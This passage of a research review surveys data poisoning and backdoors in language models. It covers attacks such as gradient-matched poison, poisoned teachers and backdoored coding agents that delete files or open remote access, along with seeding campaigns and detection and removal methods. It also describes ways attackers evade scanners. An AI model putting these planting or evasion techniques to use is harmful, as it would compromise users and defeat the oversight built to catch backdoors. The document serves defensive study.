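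The Reagan trigger was imprecise, however, because mentioning the United States also raised the rate, though by less. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the preference, worked much worse, so an attacker can't freely choose the combination. For a private authority cue, the model has to respond to one exact marker and nothing similar. Here the trigger was a familiar subject, and the payload was again a preference.

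Checks on the finished models gave mixed results. Using direct questions about what the model liked, a judge reported that something was off in every test of the ordinary pro-Reagan models, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. The same questions were much less useful on the backdoored models. Petri, a tool in which one model questions another, barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from clean ones. The researchers recommend combining these audits with checks on a dataset's source. A signature on the dataset would help with the source check by showing who supplied the text, but it can't show that the text is harmless.

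### Teaching a response that is not in the data

The students in *Phantom Transfer* learned something vague, whereas Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, taught models an exact string without ever showing it to them. Their method is a defense that lets a dataset's owner test whether someone else's model has trained on the data. The owner plants a secret prompt and response. If a model later predicts the response when given the prompt, it has almost certainly trained on the data.

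The simplest way to teach the pair would be to put it in the data, but a developer could then find it there or stop the model from repeating training text. The researchers instead used a computer search to find other token sequences that have nearly the same effect on training. The search compares two gradients, one for the secret pair and one for a candidate piece of poison:

match = cos( ∇L(secret), ∇L(poison) )

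The match is 1 if both gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. When it is high, a training step on the poison changes the model's parameters in much the same way as a step on the secret pair would, so the model learns the pair indirectly.

The test counts a secret token as learned if it is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so an unpoisoned model would have a random token in its top 20 about once in 2,500 tries. For five tokens in a row, the chance is about 1 in 10¹⁷. The researchers trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which were poisoned. The test detected the secrets, with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁵ of getting the result by chance. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change noticeably.

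This is strong evidence that a model trained on the data, but weaker evidence of control over the model, because a token in the top 20 is not necessarily one the model will write. Placing the secret directly in the data also worked better than the indirect method. The dataset owner had to know the model's design and its tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), and an outsider attacking a commercial developer often wouldn't know either. Because a search chose the tokens, the poison is unlikely to read like ordinary prose, so a filter for improbable text might remove it.

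In the experiment, the planted behaviour was one fixed string. To plant an authority cue, the poison would have to affect training the way many different examples of obedience would, rather than the way a single prompt and response would. That looks much harder, but the experiment still undermines any assumption that defenders can find the behaviour they fear by searching a corpus for it.

### From a poisoned teacher to its students

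An attacker can also poison the teacher model, so that the developer unknowingly uses it to generate harmful training data. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the attacker added 25 poisoned samples to the teacher's training data, 0.25% of the total. In the targeted attack, the teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. In an untargeted attack, the bias appeared 6 to 29 times as often in the student as in the teacher on tasks not included in the training.

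Distillation therefore made the bias worse. This is efficient for an attacker because one poisoned teacher can affect every student that learns from it, including those built by developers who never used the original dataset.

A bias is well suited to this route because it can show up in any answer the teacher writes, but a teacher with a counterfeit authority cue would behave normally until it met the marker. A developer's requests would almost never contain a secret marker, so the teacher's data would contain no examples of obeying it, and the student wouldn't learn the cue unless it passed on subliminally. An attacker could also place the marker in a shared set of requests, but would then have to poison both the requests and the teacher. The Phantom Transfer backdoor doesn't show whether a hidden trigger can pass from one model to another, because its teachers were following explicit instructions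 and had no backdoor of their own.

### Microsoft and the hijacked coding agents

In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta*, published the same month, describes such an attack in detail. Three of the five researchers named on Microsoft's post co-wrote *Kerkoporta*.

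An attacker can fine-tune an open model, plant a backdoor and publish the result as an improved coding model. Researchers did this with two Qwen3.5 models, of 4 and 9 billion parameters. The trigger was a fixed keyword in something the agent reads while working, such as a file. They planted three payloads in separate models: deleting the user's working folder, leaking every command the user types, and opening a connection that lets the attacker control the machine.

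They then placed the keyword in copies of five well-known software projects and gave the agents ordinary tasks. The results depended heavily on the amount of poison. The researchers calculated the poisoning rate relative to their 2,400 clean examples, so 50% means 1,200 poisoned examples. They also added a harmless twin for each poisoned example, so at that rate a quarter of all the examples were poisoned.

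| Poisoned examples, relative to clean ones | Attack success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | 0% |
| 25% | 33% to 63% |
| 50% | 84% to 95% |

The first row comes from tests of the command-leaking payload alone, and the other rows cover all three payloads. At the higher rates, the agents almost never ran the payload without the keyword.

Planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding, but a short run of reinforcement learning reversed much of the decline. After 12 steps, the smaller model scored 35.6% on a test of command-line tasks, compared with 31.0% for the original, so a user comparing the two on that test would have preferred the poisoned model. The attack's success rate rose slightly over the same period, from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model stayed below its original scores when the researchers counted tasks that ran out of time.

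The backdoor also worked in other harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a computer's files and commands. The researchers had built the poisoned data with Anthropic's Claude Code, but under OpenAI's Codex the attack still succeeded 37% of the time for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. They could also restrict the attack to Claude Code by making the keyword work only when a tool unique to that harness was available.

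The models had to acknowledge the trigger in their written reasoning before acting. When the researchers left this acknowledgement out of the poisoned examples, success on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. A defender monitoring the reasoning would therefore have seen what the model was about to do, although the researchers expect that more elaborate training could remove the acknowledgement.

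These results support the warning about poisoned checkpoints better than the one about poisoned datasets. Someone who publishes a model controls all of its fine-tuning and can use as much poison as they like. A contributor to a shared dataset would seldom control a quarter of it, and the attack failed outside familiar tasks when the poisoned share was lower. But the researchers always started from about 2,400 clean examples, so they can't say whether a contributor to a larger dataset would need the same share or only the same number of poisoned examples.

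The payloads were fixed actions, so the attack did not plant obedience to whatever instruction accompanied the keyword.

The experiments took place in sandboxes, and the researchers did not release the models, so *Kerkoporta* is not evidence that anyone has used such an attack in the real world. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not yet seen real use of a technique that creates a backdoor through small changes to a model's parameters. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), security researchers have found a cruder attack on public model hubs, in which files run malicious code as soon as someone loads the model. The hubs now scan for such files, but a scanner that checks what a file does when it opens can't detect what a model has learned to do later.

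## Seeding seen outside the laboratory

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew what they had planted because they trained the models themselves. Outside the laboratory, people have also published text in the hope of changing what chatbots do, and some of it has appeared in chatbots' answers. In these cases, it is much harder to tell whether the text came from the training data or from a web search the chatbot had just run.

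In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were repeating it. Schneier attributes this to training data in his title, but developers don't retrain and release a model overnight, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through web search.

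### How to tell training from search

To find out whether a model learned a phrase in training, a tester has to switch off web search and anything else that feeds the model outside text. This is easy with an open-weight model, because the tester can run it on a computer with no internet connection. With a commercial chatbot, the tester has to take the company's word that search is off.

If the phrase still works offline, its ordinary meaning may be the reason. For example, a famous hacker's name might lead a model to comply because many news stories describe what the hacker does. The tester should also try similar phrases that nobody seeded, such as other names with the same punctuation.

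An older version of the model, trained before the seeding began, provides another comparison. Versions differ in many ways, so a change in the phrase's effect means little unless the unseeded phrases changed less. Let S be the share of tests in which the model obeys the seeded phrase, and C the average share for the unseeded ones, with 1 marking the newer version and 0 the older:

effect = (S₁ − C₁) − (S₀ − C₀)

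Suppose the newer version obeys the seeded phrase in 60% of tests and similar phrases in 25%, while the older version obeys them in 20% and 18%. The gap is 35 percentage points in the newer version and 2 in the older, so the effect is 33 points. If each of the four figures comes from 200 tests, chance alone would rarely produce an effect larger than about 14 points.

The choice of task also determines what the test measures. Checking whether the phrase gets a forbidden answer measures permission, as with Rando and Tramèr's SUDO. To measure authority, the tester could put the phrase in a simulated web page, next to a harmless instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and record which one the model follows. A positive result still wouldn't show who spread the phrase or whether they meant to influence a model.

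### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

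A month later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had tested 10 leading chatbots on false claims spread by the network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that the chatbots debunked them in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

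Sadeghi and Blachez also had evidence of intent. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, had told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But the audit didn't distinguish what chatbots had learned in training from what they found through search, and Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data".

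A chatbot repeating a falsehood doesn't show that anyone was targeting chatbots. Lawfare gives the example of Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation whose stories spread so widely that they eventually appear in search results.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged NewsGuard's conclusions. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions or its rules for sorting answers, and had relied on obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They also accused it of mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The Decoder's figures have a separate category for debunked claims, so this last objection depends on how NewsGuard sorted individual answers, which outsiders can't check.

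In April 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 the same 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| About widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
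| Matched to very specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. In their view, successful manipulation would have produced such citations across all types of question, not just obscure ones.

Data voids explain the citations well, but this is weak evidence against a training effect. The researchers used the chatbots' ordinary web versions, where a citation mainly reflects what a search found. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda citations, while Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Those answers could have come from training or other websites, or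 been made up. The researchers consider the last less likely because several chatbots supported the same false claims.

Planted text should have the most influence where little else exists on a topic, in training as well as in search, so a concentration on obscure questions doesn't favour either explanation. An attacker who invents a counterfeit authority cue creates a data void, because no reputable website would have a page explaining that the cue does not carry the operator's authority.

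There is good evidence that Pravda articles reach chatbots through search, but no evidence that they changed a model in training. Some of the articles probably did enter training data, since the network published 3.6 million in 2024 and the filters that Graf and colleagues tested let some planted text through. However, the articles spread false claims rather than teaching a model whom to obey.

### A jailbreaker's name

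Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a well-known jailbreaker who publishes his prompts online. If many of these prompts carry his name, a model that trains on them might learn to treat the name itself as a signal to drop its rules.

Lakera, an AI security company, claims that this happened to Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It says that typing a short form of the jailbreaker's name was enough to remove all the model's safeguards, and that the "likely cause" was that Grok's training data was full of jailbreak prompts posted on X. The only evidence it cites is one X post, and no controlled test or confirmation from xAI seems to be public.

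If the claim is true, the Grok case is the closest real-world parallel to a planted cue, though whoever posted the prompts may not have meant to plant one. But Grok may instead have searched for the name and found the prompts online, or inferred from the name what kind of answer the user wanted. People who share a successful jailbreak also rarely report how many attempts failed. The phrase reportedly gave permission, as SUDO did, rather than authority over another source's instructions.

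A more detailed claim concerns R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) describe a prompt that asked R1 to look into Pliny's work and then jailbreak itself in the same way. They report that the prompt worked without an internet connection, and conclude that R1 had been trained on Pliny's public GitHub repository, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. The timing fits a July 2024 prediction by Dominick Romano, a host of online discussions about AI, that planted data would take about six months to affect new models.

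If web search really was off, the model can't have retrieved the repository. But the prompt openly asked for a jailbroken answer, and a model with weak safeguards might have complied even if the repository wasn't in its training data. Figueroa and Pliny report no comparison with an earlier DeepSeek model or with the same request under another name. Pliny also had an interest in the result. R1's parameters are public, so anyone could still run these comparisons offline.

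The story has also become more elaborate as it has been retold. Lakera describes hidden prompts in code comments that taught the model a backdoor phrase, whereas Figueroa and Pliny describe an openly published collection of jailbreaks.

Search was clearly responsible in another episode from the same period. The Stack reports that Pliny used an 11-word request to make Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene song lyrics. Pliny said the request made the model's search tool fetch instructions he had seeded online months earlier. Some observers called this training-data poisoning. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified it as indirect prompt injection, but added that the same text could poison a model later trained on it. An attacker could therefore publish a page that works immediately through search and might also work through training a year later.

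### Corrupted text for crawlers

Opponents of AI have been more open about trying to influence training. In January 2026, an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead AI crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the group as wanting "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which it considers a threat to humanity. A source told *The Register* that the group's members work for major US AI companies.

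By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* had described a growing movement that aimed to make future models less useful. Its size is hard to judge. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that discussed or reported some action against AI. Only 151 of these (4.6%) involved data poisoning, not counting tools that alter images. But their sample didn't include a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI, which had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

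A public filtering pipeline for code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's output, almost as much as it kept of genuine code from GitHub (95.0%). Yet Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found fabricated facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain samples they examined.

They also found 564 documents in Common Crawl that came from Poison Fountain or from crawler traps, which are sites that generate endless pages to waste a crawler's time. That is more than twice the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, but theirs all repeated the same association, and unrelated errors don't reinforce one another. General damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, and 564 documents are a negligible share of an archive with billions of pages.

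Nobody appears to have measured any harm from these campaigns to a trained model. Their one visible success came through search. In June 2026, members of the Reddit group posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after JD Vance bit him. For a time afterward, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users AI summaries saying that Trump had died on June 7. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reported the error on June 25 and noted that DuckDuckGo's AI tools use models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. Those companies had released the models before anyone wrote the posts, so training can't explain the error. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the group's posts are clearly satire.

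### No confirmed case

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published case showing that text planted by an outsider taught a commercial model to obey a phrase. The hijacked coding agents in Minnich and colleagues' warning were laboratory models. An expert quoted by The Stack points to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to produce racist abuse in 2016. Those users changed Tay through the data it learned from, but they did so openly and planted no hidden trigger.

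The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. The episodes above became public because the people behind them wanted attention or because ordinary users could see the false answers. Someone who had planted a private authority cue would have good reason to keep quiet, and nobody else would know which phrase to test.

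## Searching a trained model for planted triggers

A developer or an outside auditor can also examine the finished model. They may try to detect whether it has a backdoor, find what activates it (trigger recovery), or remove the planted behaviour. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

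### Eight hundred poisoned models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, fine-tuned from six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In most cases, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Some backdoors switched off refusals. Others made the model label dangerous requests as safe, answer in a gloomy tone or criticise a particular person. The triggers included a single short word, a phrase giving the year, various names for Joe Biden and a slangy writing style.

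The searcher in this benchmark has the model's parameters and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. In a blog post about the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. By a good backdoor, they mean one that leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since nobody would use a model that failed routine checks. Such a backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. Models also follow countless harmless rules of the same form. For example, a model answers in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", which differs from an attack only in its harmless purpose. A search for any phrase that changes behaviour would therefore return a huge number of harmless ones.

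The simplest search is to test tokens one at a time. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the real trigger to the list, put each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, trigger and objective, and was in the top three in 17.

The real trigger was on the list, so this result shows how well a trigger stands out when tested, but not whether a searcher would think to test it. This limitation hardly matters for single-token triggers, because a searcher can test the whole vocabulary. But 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs, and testing every pair on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion replies.

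### Why searches turn up jailbreaks

Many tokens other than the planted trigger also caused the misbehaviour. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger stopped the model from refusing in 97% of tests, but the median random token did so in 53%. One Qwen model was supposed to call dangerous requests safe only after the trigger, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect. In another Qwen model, the real trigger ranked 345th.

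These models had become easy to jailbreak in general, so a token that gets a harmful answer is weak evidence that someone planted it. Hughes and colleagues point out that being this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, which helps detect poisoning even when the search fails to recover the trigger.

Prompt optimisation can also find ways to jailbreak a model without finding the planted trigger. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard method for building jailbreaks, uses the model's gradients to adjust a short suffix, here five tokens long, until the model is likely to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. Any suffix that does this meets the objective, and nothing steers the search towards the one the attacker chose. A second version also rewarded suffixes that moved the model's hidden states away from refusal. It produced more effective jailbreaks, but neither version recovered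 a planted trigger.

To tell triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers looked at how the model arrives at a refusal. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly a model with parameters θ leans towards refusing the input x, as read from its hidden states. The matrix

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

describes how a small change in the input alters each parameter's influence on B. Its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the size of the strongest such effect. For a candidate string c, the researchers compare this value with and without the string:

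ρ(c) = σ₁(x with c) / σ₁(x)

They propose that a jailbreak only lowers the refusal signal, whereas a trigger bypasses the parameters that normally produce refusals, so a trigger should have a low ratio. Hughes and colleagues report that a vocabulary scan combining this curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG.

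The comparison somewhat favours the scan, because a scan picks from a list while GCG has to assemble the trigger. When the researchers used curvature as a filter, discarding every candidate with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. But their description of the method sets the cut-off at 0.70, so the filter still needs a test with a cut-off fixed in advance.

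### Unrealistic test subjects

Hughes and colleagues warn that simple backdoors like theirs are unrealistic. Cheap fine-tuning changed the models in ways that might stop people from using them. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. (A defender would struggle to use this as a warning sign, because the comparison requires a clean version of the same model.) The researchers also expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than on a few tokens.

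A search method that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones, but success on simple backdoors is only weak evidence that it would find sophisticated ones. The crude training may have made the search harder in one respect, because a more careful attacker might produce a model with fewer accidental jailbreaks, which would make a single-token trigger stand out more.

### A contest to find the password

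Searchers had more help in a 2024 public contest. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers planted a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 models, using the SUDO method and poisoning 25% of the preference data. Entrants knew that every model had a trigger and that it switched off refusals. For each model, they submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens, and a reward model scored how harmful the answers became. One of the 12 entries contained an exact trigger, and the same entrant's guess for another model differed from the trigger by only an exclamation mark.

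The two best entries relied on comparing five models trained from the same base, which an auditor with only one suspect model can't do. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and training on a trigger shifts the embeddings of the trigger's tokens. The tokens whose embeddings differed most between the five models therefore probably belonged to a trigger. For four of the models, the winning team used this to narrow 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Another entrant found fragments including "arm", "Is" and "Real" and guessed the rest of the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal".

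The jailbreak problem also arose in the contest. For one model, the winning team's string produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger did, and the two shared no tokens.

### Probes that flag a prompt

Anthropic published a different kind of detector in 2024, using the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Its probes don't search for the trigger. They read the model's hidden states at the end of a prompt and predict whether it is about to misbehave. To build one, the researchers asked the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other, and subtracted the second hidden state from the first. A new prompt with hidden state h then gets the score

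score = h · (h(yes) − h(no))

Neither text contains the trigger or the payload. The probes still achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning a random prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a random ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time.

Such a probe flags individual prompts, so it won't reveal a backdoor to a developer who never happens to test the trigger. It could still raise an alarm when the attacker uses the backdoor, but most alarms would be false because triggers are rare. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the developer sets the probe to catch 95% of these and wrongly flag 1% of the others. In a million prompts, it would catch nine or ten attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

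The probes may also have worked because of how Anthropic made the models. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, so the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts must have been very prominent in the hidden states. Anthropic suggests that the planting process may have made it so prominent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that probes like these can be useful detectors without revealing what causes the behaviour.

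Other probes, such as those in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, learned from labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a defender facing an unknown trigger doesn't have. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that if a trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function, no probe trained on a feasible number of examples can beat random guessing on new inputs. An attacker who can only poison data would probably struggle to plant a trigger that complex. In Kaneko's experiments, even requiring more strings in the trigger raised the number of poisoned examples needed.

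### Making a model leak its poison

Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built Microsoft's scanner around this weakness. They give the suspect model only the formatting tokens that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue 510 times with different settings. Poisoned models often wrote out their own training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and scores each one as a possible trigger c:

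score(c) = γ A(c) + δ H(c) + ζ D(c)

A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, H measures how unpredictable the model's reply is, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual reply. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight these terms. All three terms tend to be low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt and then gives a narrow range of unusual replies. Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to test prompts and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor.

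The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to inexact versions of it. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor.

The table compares what each search needs with what it achieved.

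| Search | Access | Known in advance | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest (Rando and colleagues) | Parameters of five sibling models | Every model has a trigger that stops refusals | Best entrant: one exact trigger in five, one nearly exact | No clean models to test |
| Probes (Anthropic) | Hidden states for each prompt | Neither trigger nor payload | AUROC above 99% for prompts | Depend on the chosen threshold |
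| Token scan (Hughes and colleagues) | Ability to run the model | Payload | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many unplanted tokens also worked |
| Curvature scan (Hughes and colleagues) | Parameters | Payload | 42% of triggers | No rate reported |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files | Neither trigger nor payload | 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |

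Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. But Microsoft's scanner did find 10 of 12 poisoned Llama models, while ICLScan, an older method, found 5 even when the researchers gave it the exact payload.

These results support a weaker form of the claim that a defender must know the attacker's objective. The scanner can collect and rank suspicious strings without that knowledge, but a searcher needs some idea of the objective to recognise the dangerous ones, because in the last step someone has to decide which changes in behaviour count. The researchers wrote one test for repeated fixed replies and another for insecure code, and a different payload might need a different test.

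Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner can't examine a commercial model through its public interface and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model and notes that the scanner doesn't inspect an agent's external memory.

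### Attackers who expect a search

Search methods look less reliable once the attacker knows about them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read a token of the trigger from a model's parameters without running the model. When attackers arranged their training to avoid the part of the parameters that the method reads, it recovered a token from 0 of 16 models, and the backdoors still worked every time. Adding the detection score to the training loss as a penalty also defeated the method.

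Hughes and colleagues tried something similar by training backdoored models to match a clean model's hidden states on ordinary inputs. Backdoors that changed the model's tone still worked about 68% of the time, excluding failed runs on the 8-billion-parameter model. Backdoors meant to bypass refusals worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this training.

Both kinds of attack require control of the training process, which someone who posts documents or contributes a dataset doesn't have. But a contributor can make a trigger more precise through the data alone. To limit bad behaviour, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trained models to show an unwanted trait when the prompt contained one password, and included clean examples with wrong passwords. Even the most effective wrong or altered password then brought out the trait much less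 than the right one. An attacker could use the same technique to remove the imprecision that helps Microsoft's scanner, a possibility Bullwinkel and colleagues also raise.

Benchmarks may overstate how well detectors work for another reason. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues question whether detectors that do well on standard tests would find backdoors in the wild. According to Hughes and colleagues, that paper found that detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. An outsider who poisons a tiny share of a web corpus can't control how intensively the backdoor is trained, so results from heavily poisoned models may not apply.

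### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences don't search for the trigger. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* describes a method that merges the attacker's backdoor with the defender's own and then breaks both. The defender invents four triggers and puts each in 1% of the training examples, paired with a string of random words. The defender then uses 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check, to train the model to answer normally even when one of the invented triggers appears.

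Let x be an ordinary request with the correct reply y, x′ the same request with an invented trigger, and y′ the random words. If π is the probability that the model gives a reply, the loss in this second stage is

L = −log π(y | x) − λ log σ( π(y | x′) / π(y′ | x′) )

Here σ is the function SecAlign also uses, and λ is 0.1. The first term preserves the model's ability to answer ordinary requests. The second term falls as the correct reply to a triggered request becomes more likely than the random words.

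In the tests, the attacker had poisoned 20% of the examples to make the model insult users. The four kinds of trigger worked 84% to 96% of the time in Llama 2 7B and 49% to 88% in Qwen3-8B. After the defence, no trigger worked more than 0.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples but without the invented triggers left three of the four Llama backdoors working at least 80% of the time. But the defended Qwen models handled 77% to 81% of ordinary requests properly, compared with 90% for a model that had never been trained on poisoned data.

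The defender needs control of the fine-tuning and its data, so this method suits a developer who distrusts a dataset but not someone who downloads a finished model. *BackFlush* (2026) uses added backdoors for detection as well. A model that already has a backdoor learns another more easily, so its loss on the new one starts lower than a clean model's. BackFlush's removal step cut backdoor success rates from 95–99% to 1–4% in one version and below 1% in another. The first version noticeably damaged the model's text quality, while the second largely preserved it.

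The Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, November 2026) described three further methods. One searches the small add-ons that developers use to adapt a model, finds the directions through which a backdoor acts, and removes those directions without retraining. It reduced attack success from nearly 100% to less than 10%. Another adds an extra block to the model and steers the backdoor into it during training, so that the developer can switch the block off before release. In most tests across four model families, this reduced attack success to 0–10%.

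The third method is the most useful to an auditor because it requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The researchers make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor in each. Components that change in the same way across the copies probably help backdoors in general turn triggers into actions. They suppress those components, then briefly retrain the model on ordinary tasks to restore its quality. Antipov reports that this worked against planted refusals, altered answers and dangerous code, but gives no success rate.

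Deleting parts of a model is less dependable. When Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, one of the main components of a language model, the success rate of backdoors against refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, and scores on a general knowledge test dropped by about a quarter. With 90% of the targeted parts removed, the gloomy-tone backdoor worked 61% to 81% of the time, more often than before the removal, although the model did no better than guessing on general knowledge.

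In these tests, removal worked on planted answers, refusals and insecure code. To target a counterfeit authority cue, a developer might plant invented markers that make the model obey any harmless instruction, then train it to ignore the markers. This would resemble the attacker's backdoor more closely than random words do, but the idea still needs to be tested.

### Testing for counterfeit authority

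Someone searching for a counterfeit authority cue already knows part of the attacker's objective, which is to make the model obey instructions it shouldn't. The tester could put any candidate string, not just a seeded phrase, in a simulated web page with a harmless instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and check whether the model follows that instruction. This is easier than looking for a hidden command because the tester doesn't have to guess what the attacker will eventually order.

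Microsoft's scanner adds each candidate trigger to a simple prompt with no conflicting instructions. An authority cue would have no instruction to promote over another there, so even the correct string might appear to do nothing. If the tester added an instruction, the reply would vary with that instruction and would not necessarily become more predictable.

Methods that look for the attacker's content would have similar trouble. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model on 141 kinds of task, chooses the three where their predictions differ most, and looks for phrases that recur only in the fine-tuned model's answers. This works without access to the parameters and could expose a planted slogan, but a model that obeys marked text has no such phrase to repeat.

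Role probes, which researchers train on the same text wrapped in different role tags, could provide a second measurement. This is a proposal, not an established test. Let R(c) be the probability that the probe assigns to the system and user roles combined when it reads an instruction on a web page with the candidate c in front of it. Let R₀ be the average for similar strings that nobody planted. Then

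role shift = R(c) − R₀

If R(c) is 70% and R₀ is 15%, the candidate shifts the instruction's apparent role by 55 percentage points. A meaningless string that caused such a shift and also made the model obey would be a strong suspect. If obedience rose without a shift, the model might have learned to follow anything between two markers without mistaking it for the user's words. Researchers could test the method by planting a marker like Chen and colleagues' in one of two otherwise identical models and checking whether the measurements reveal it.

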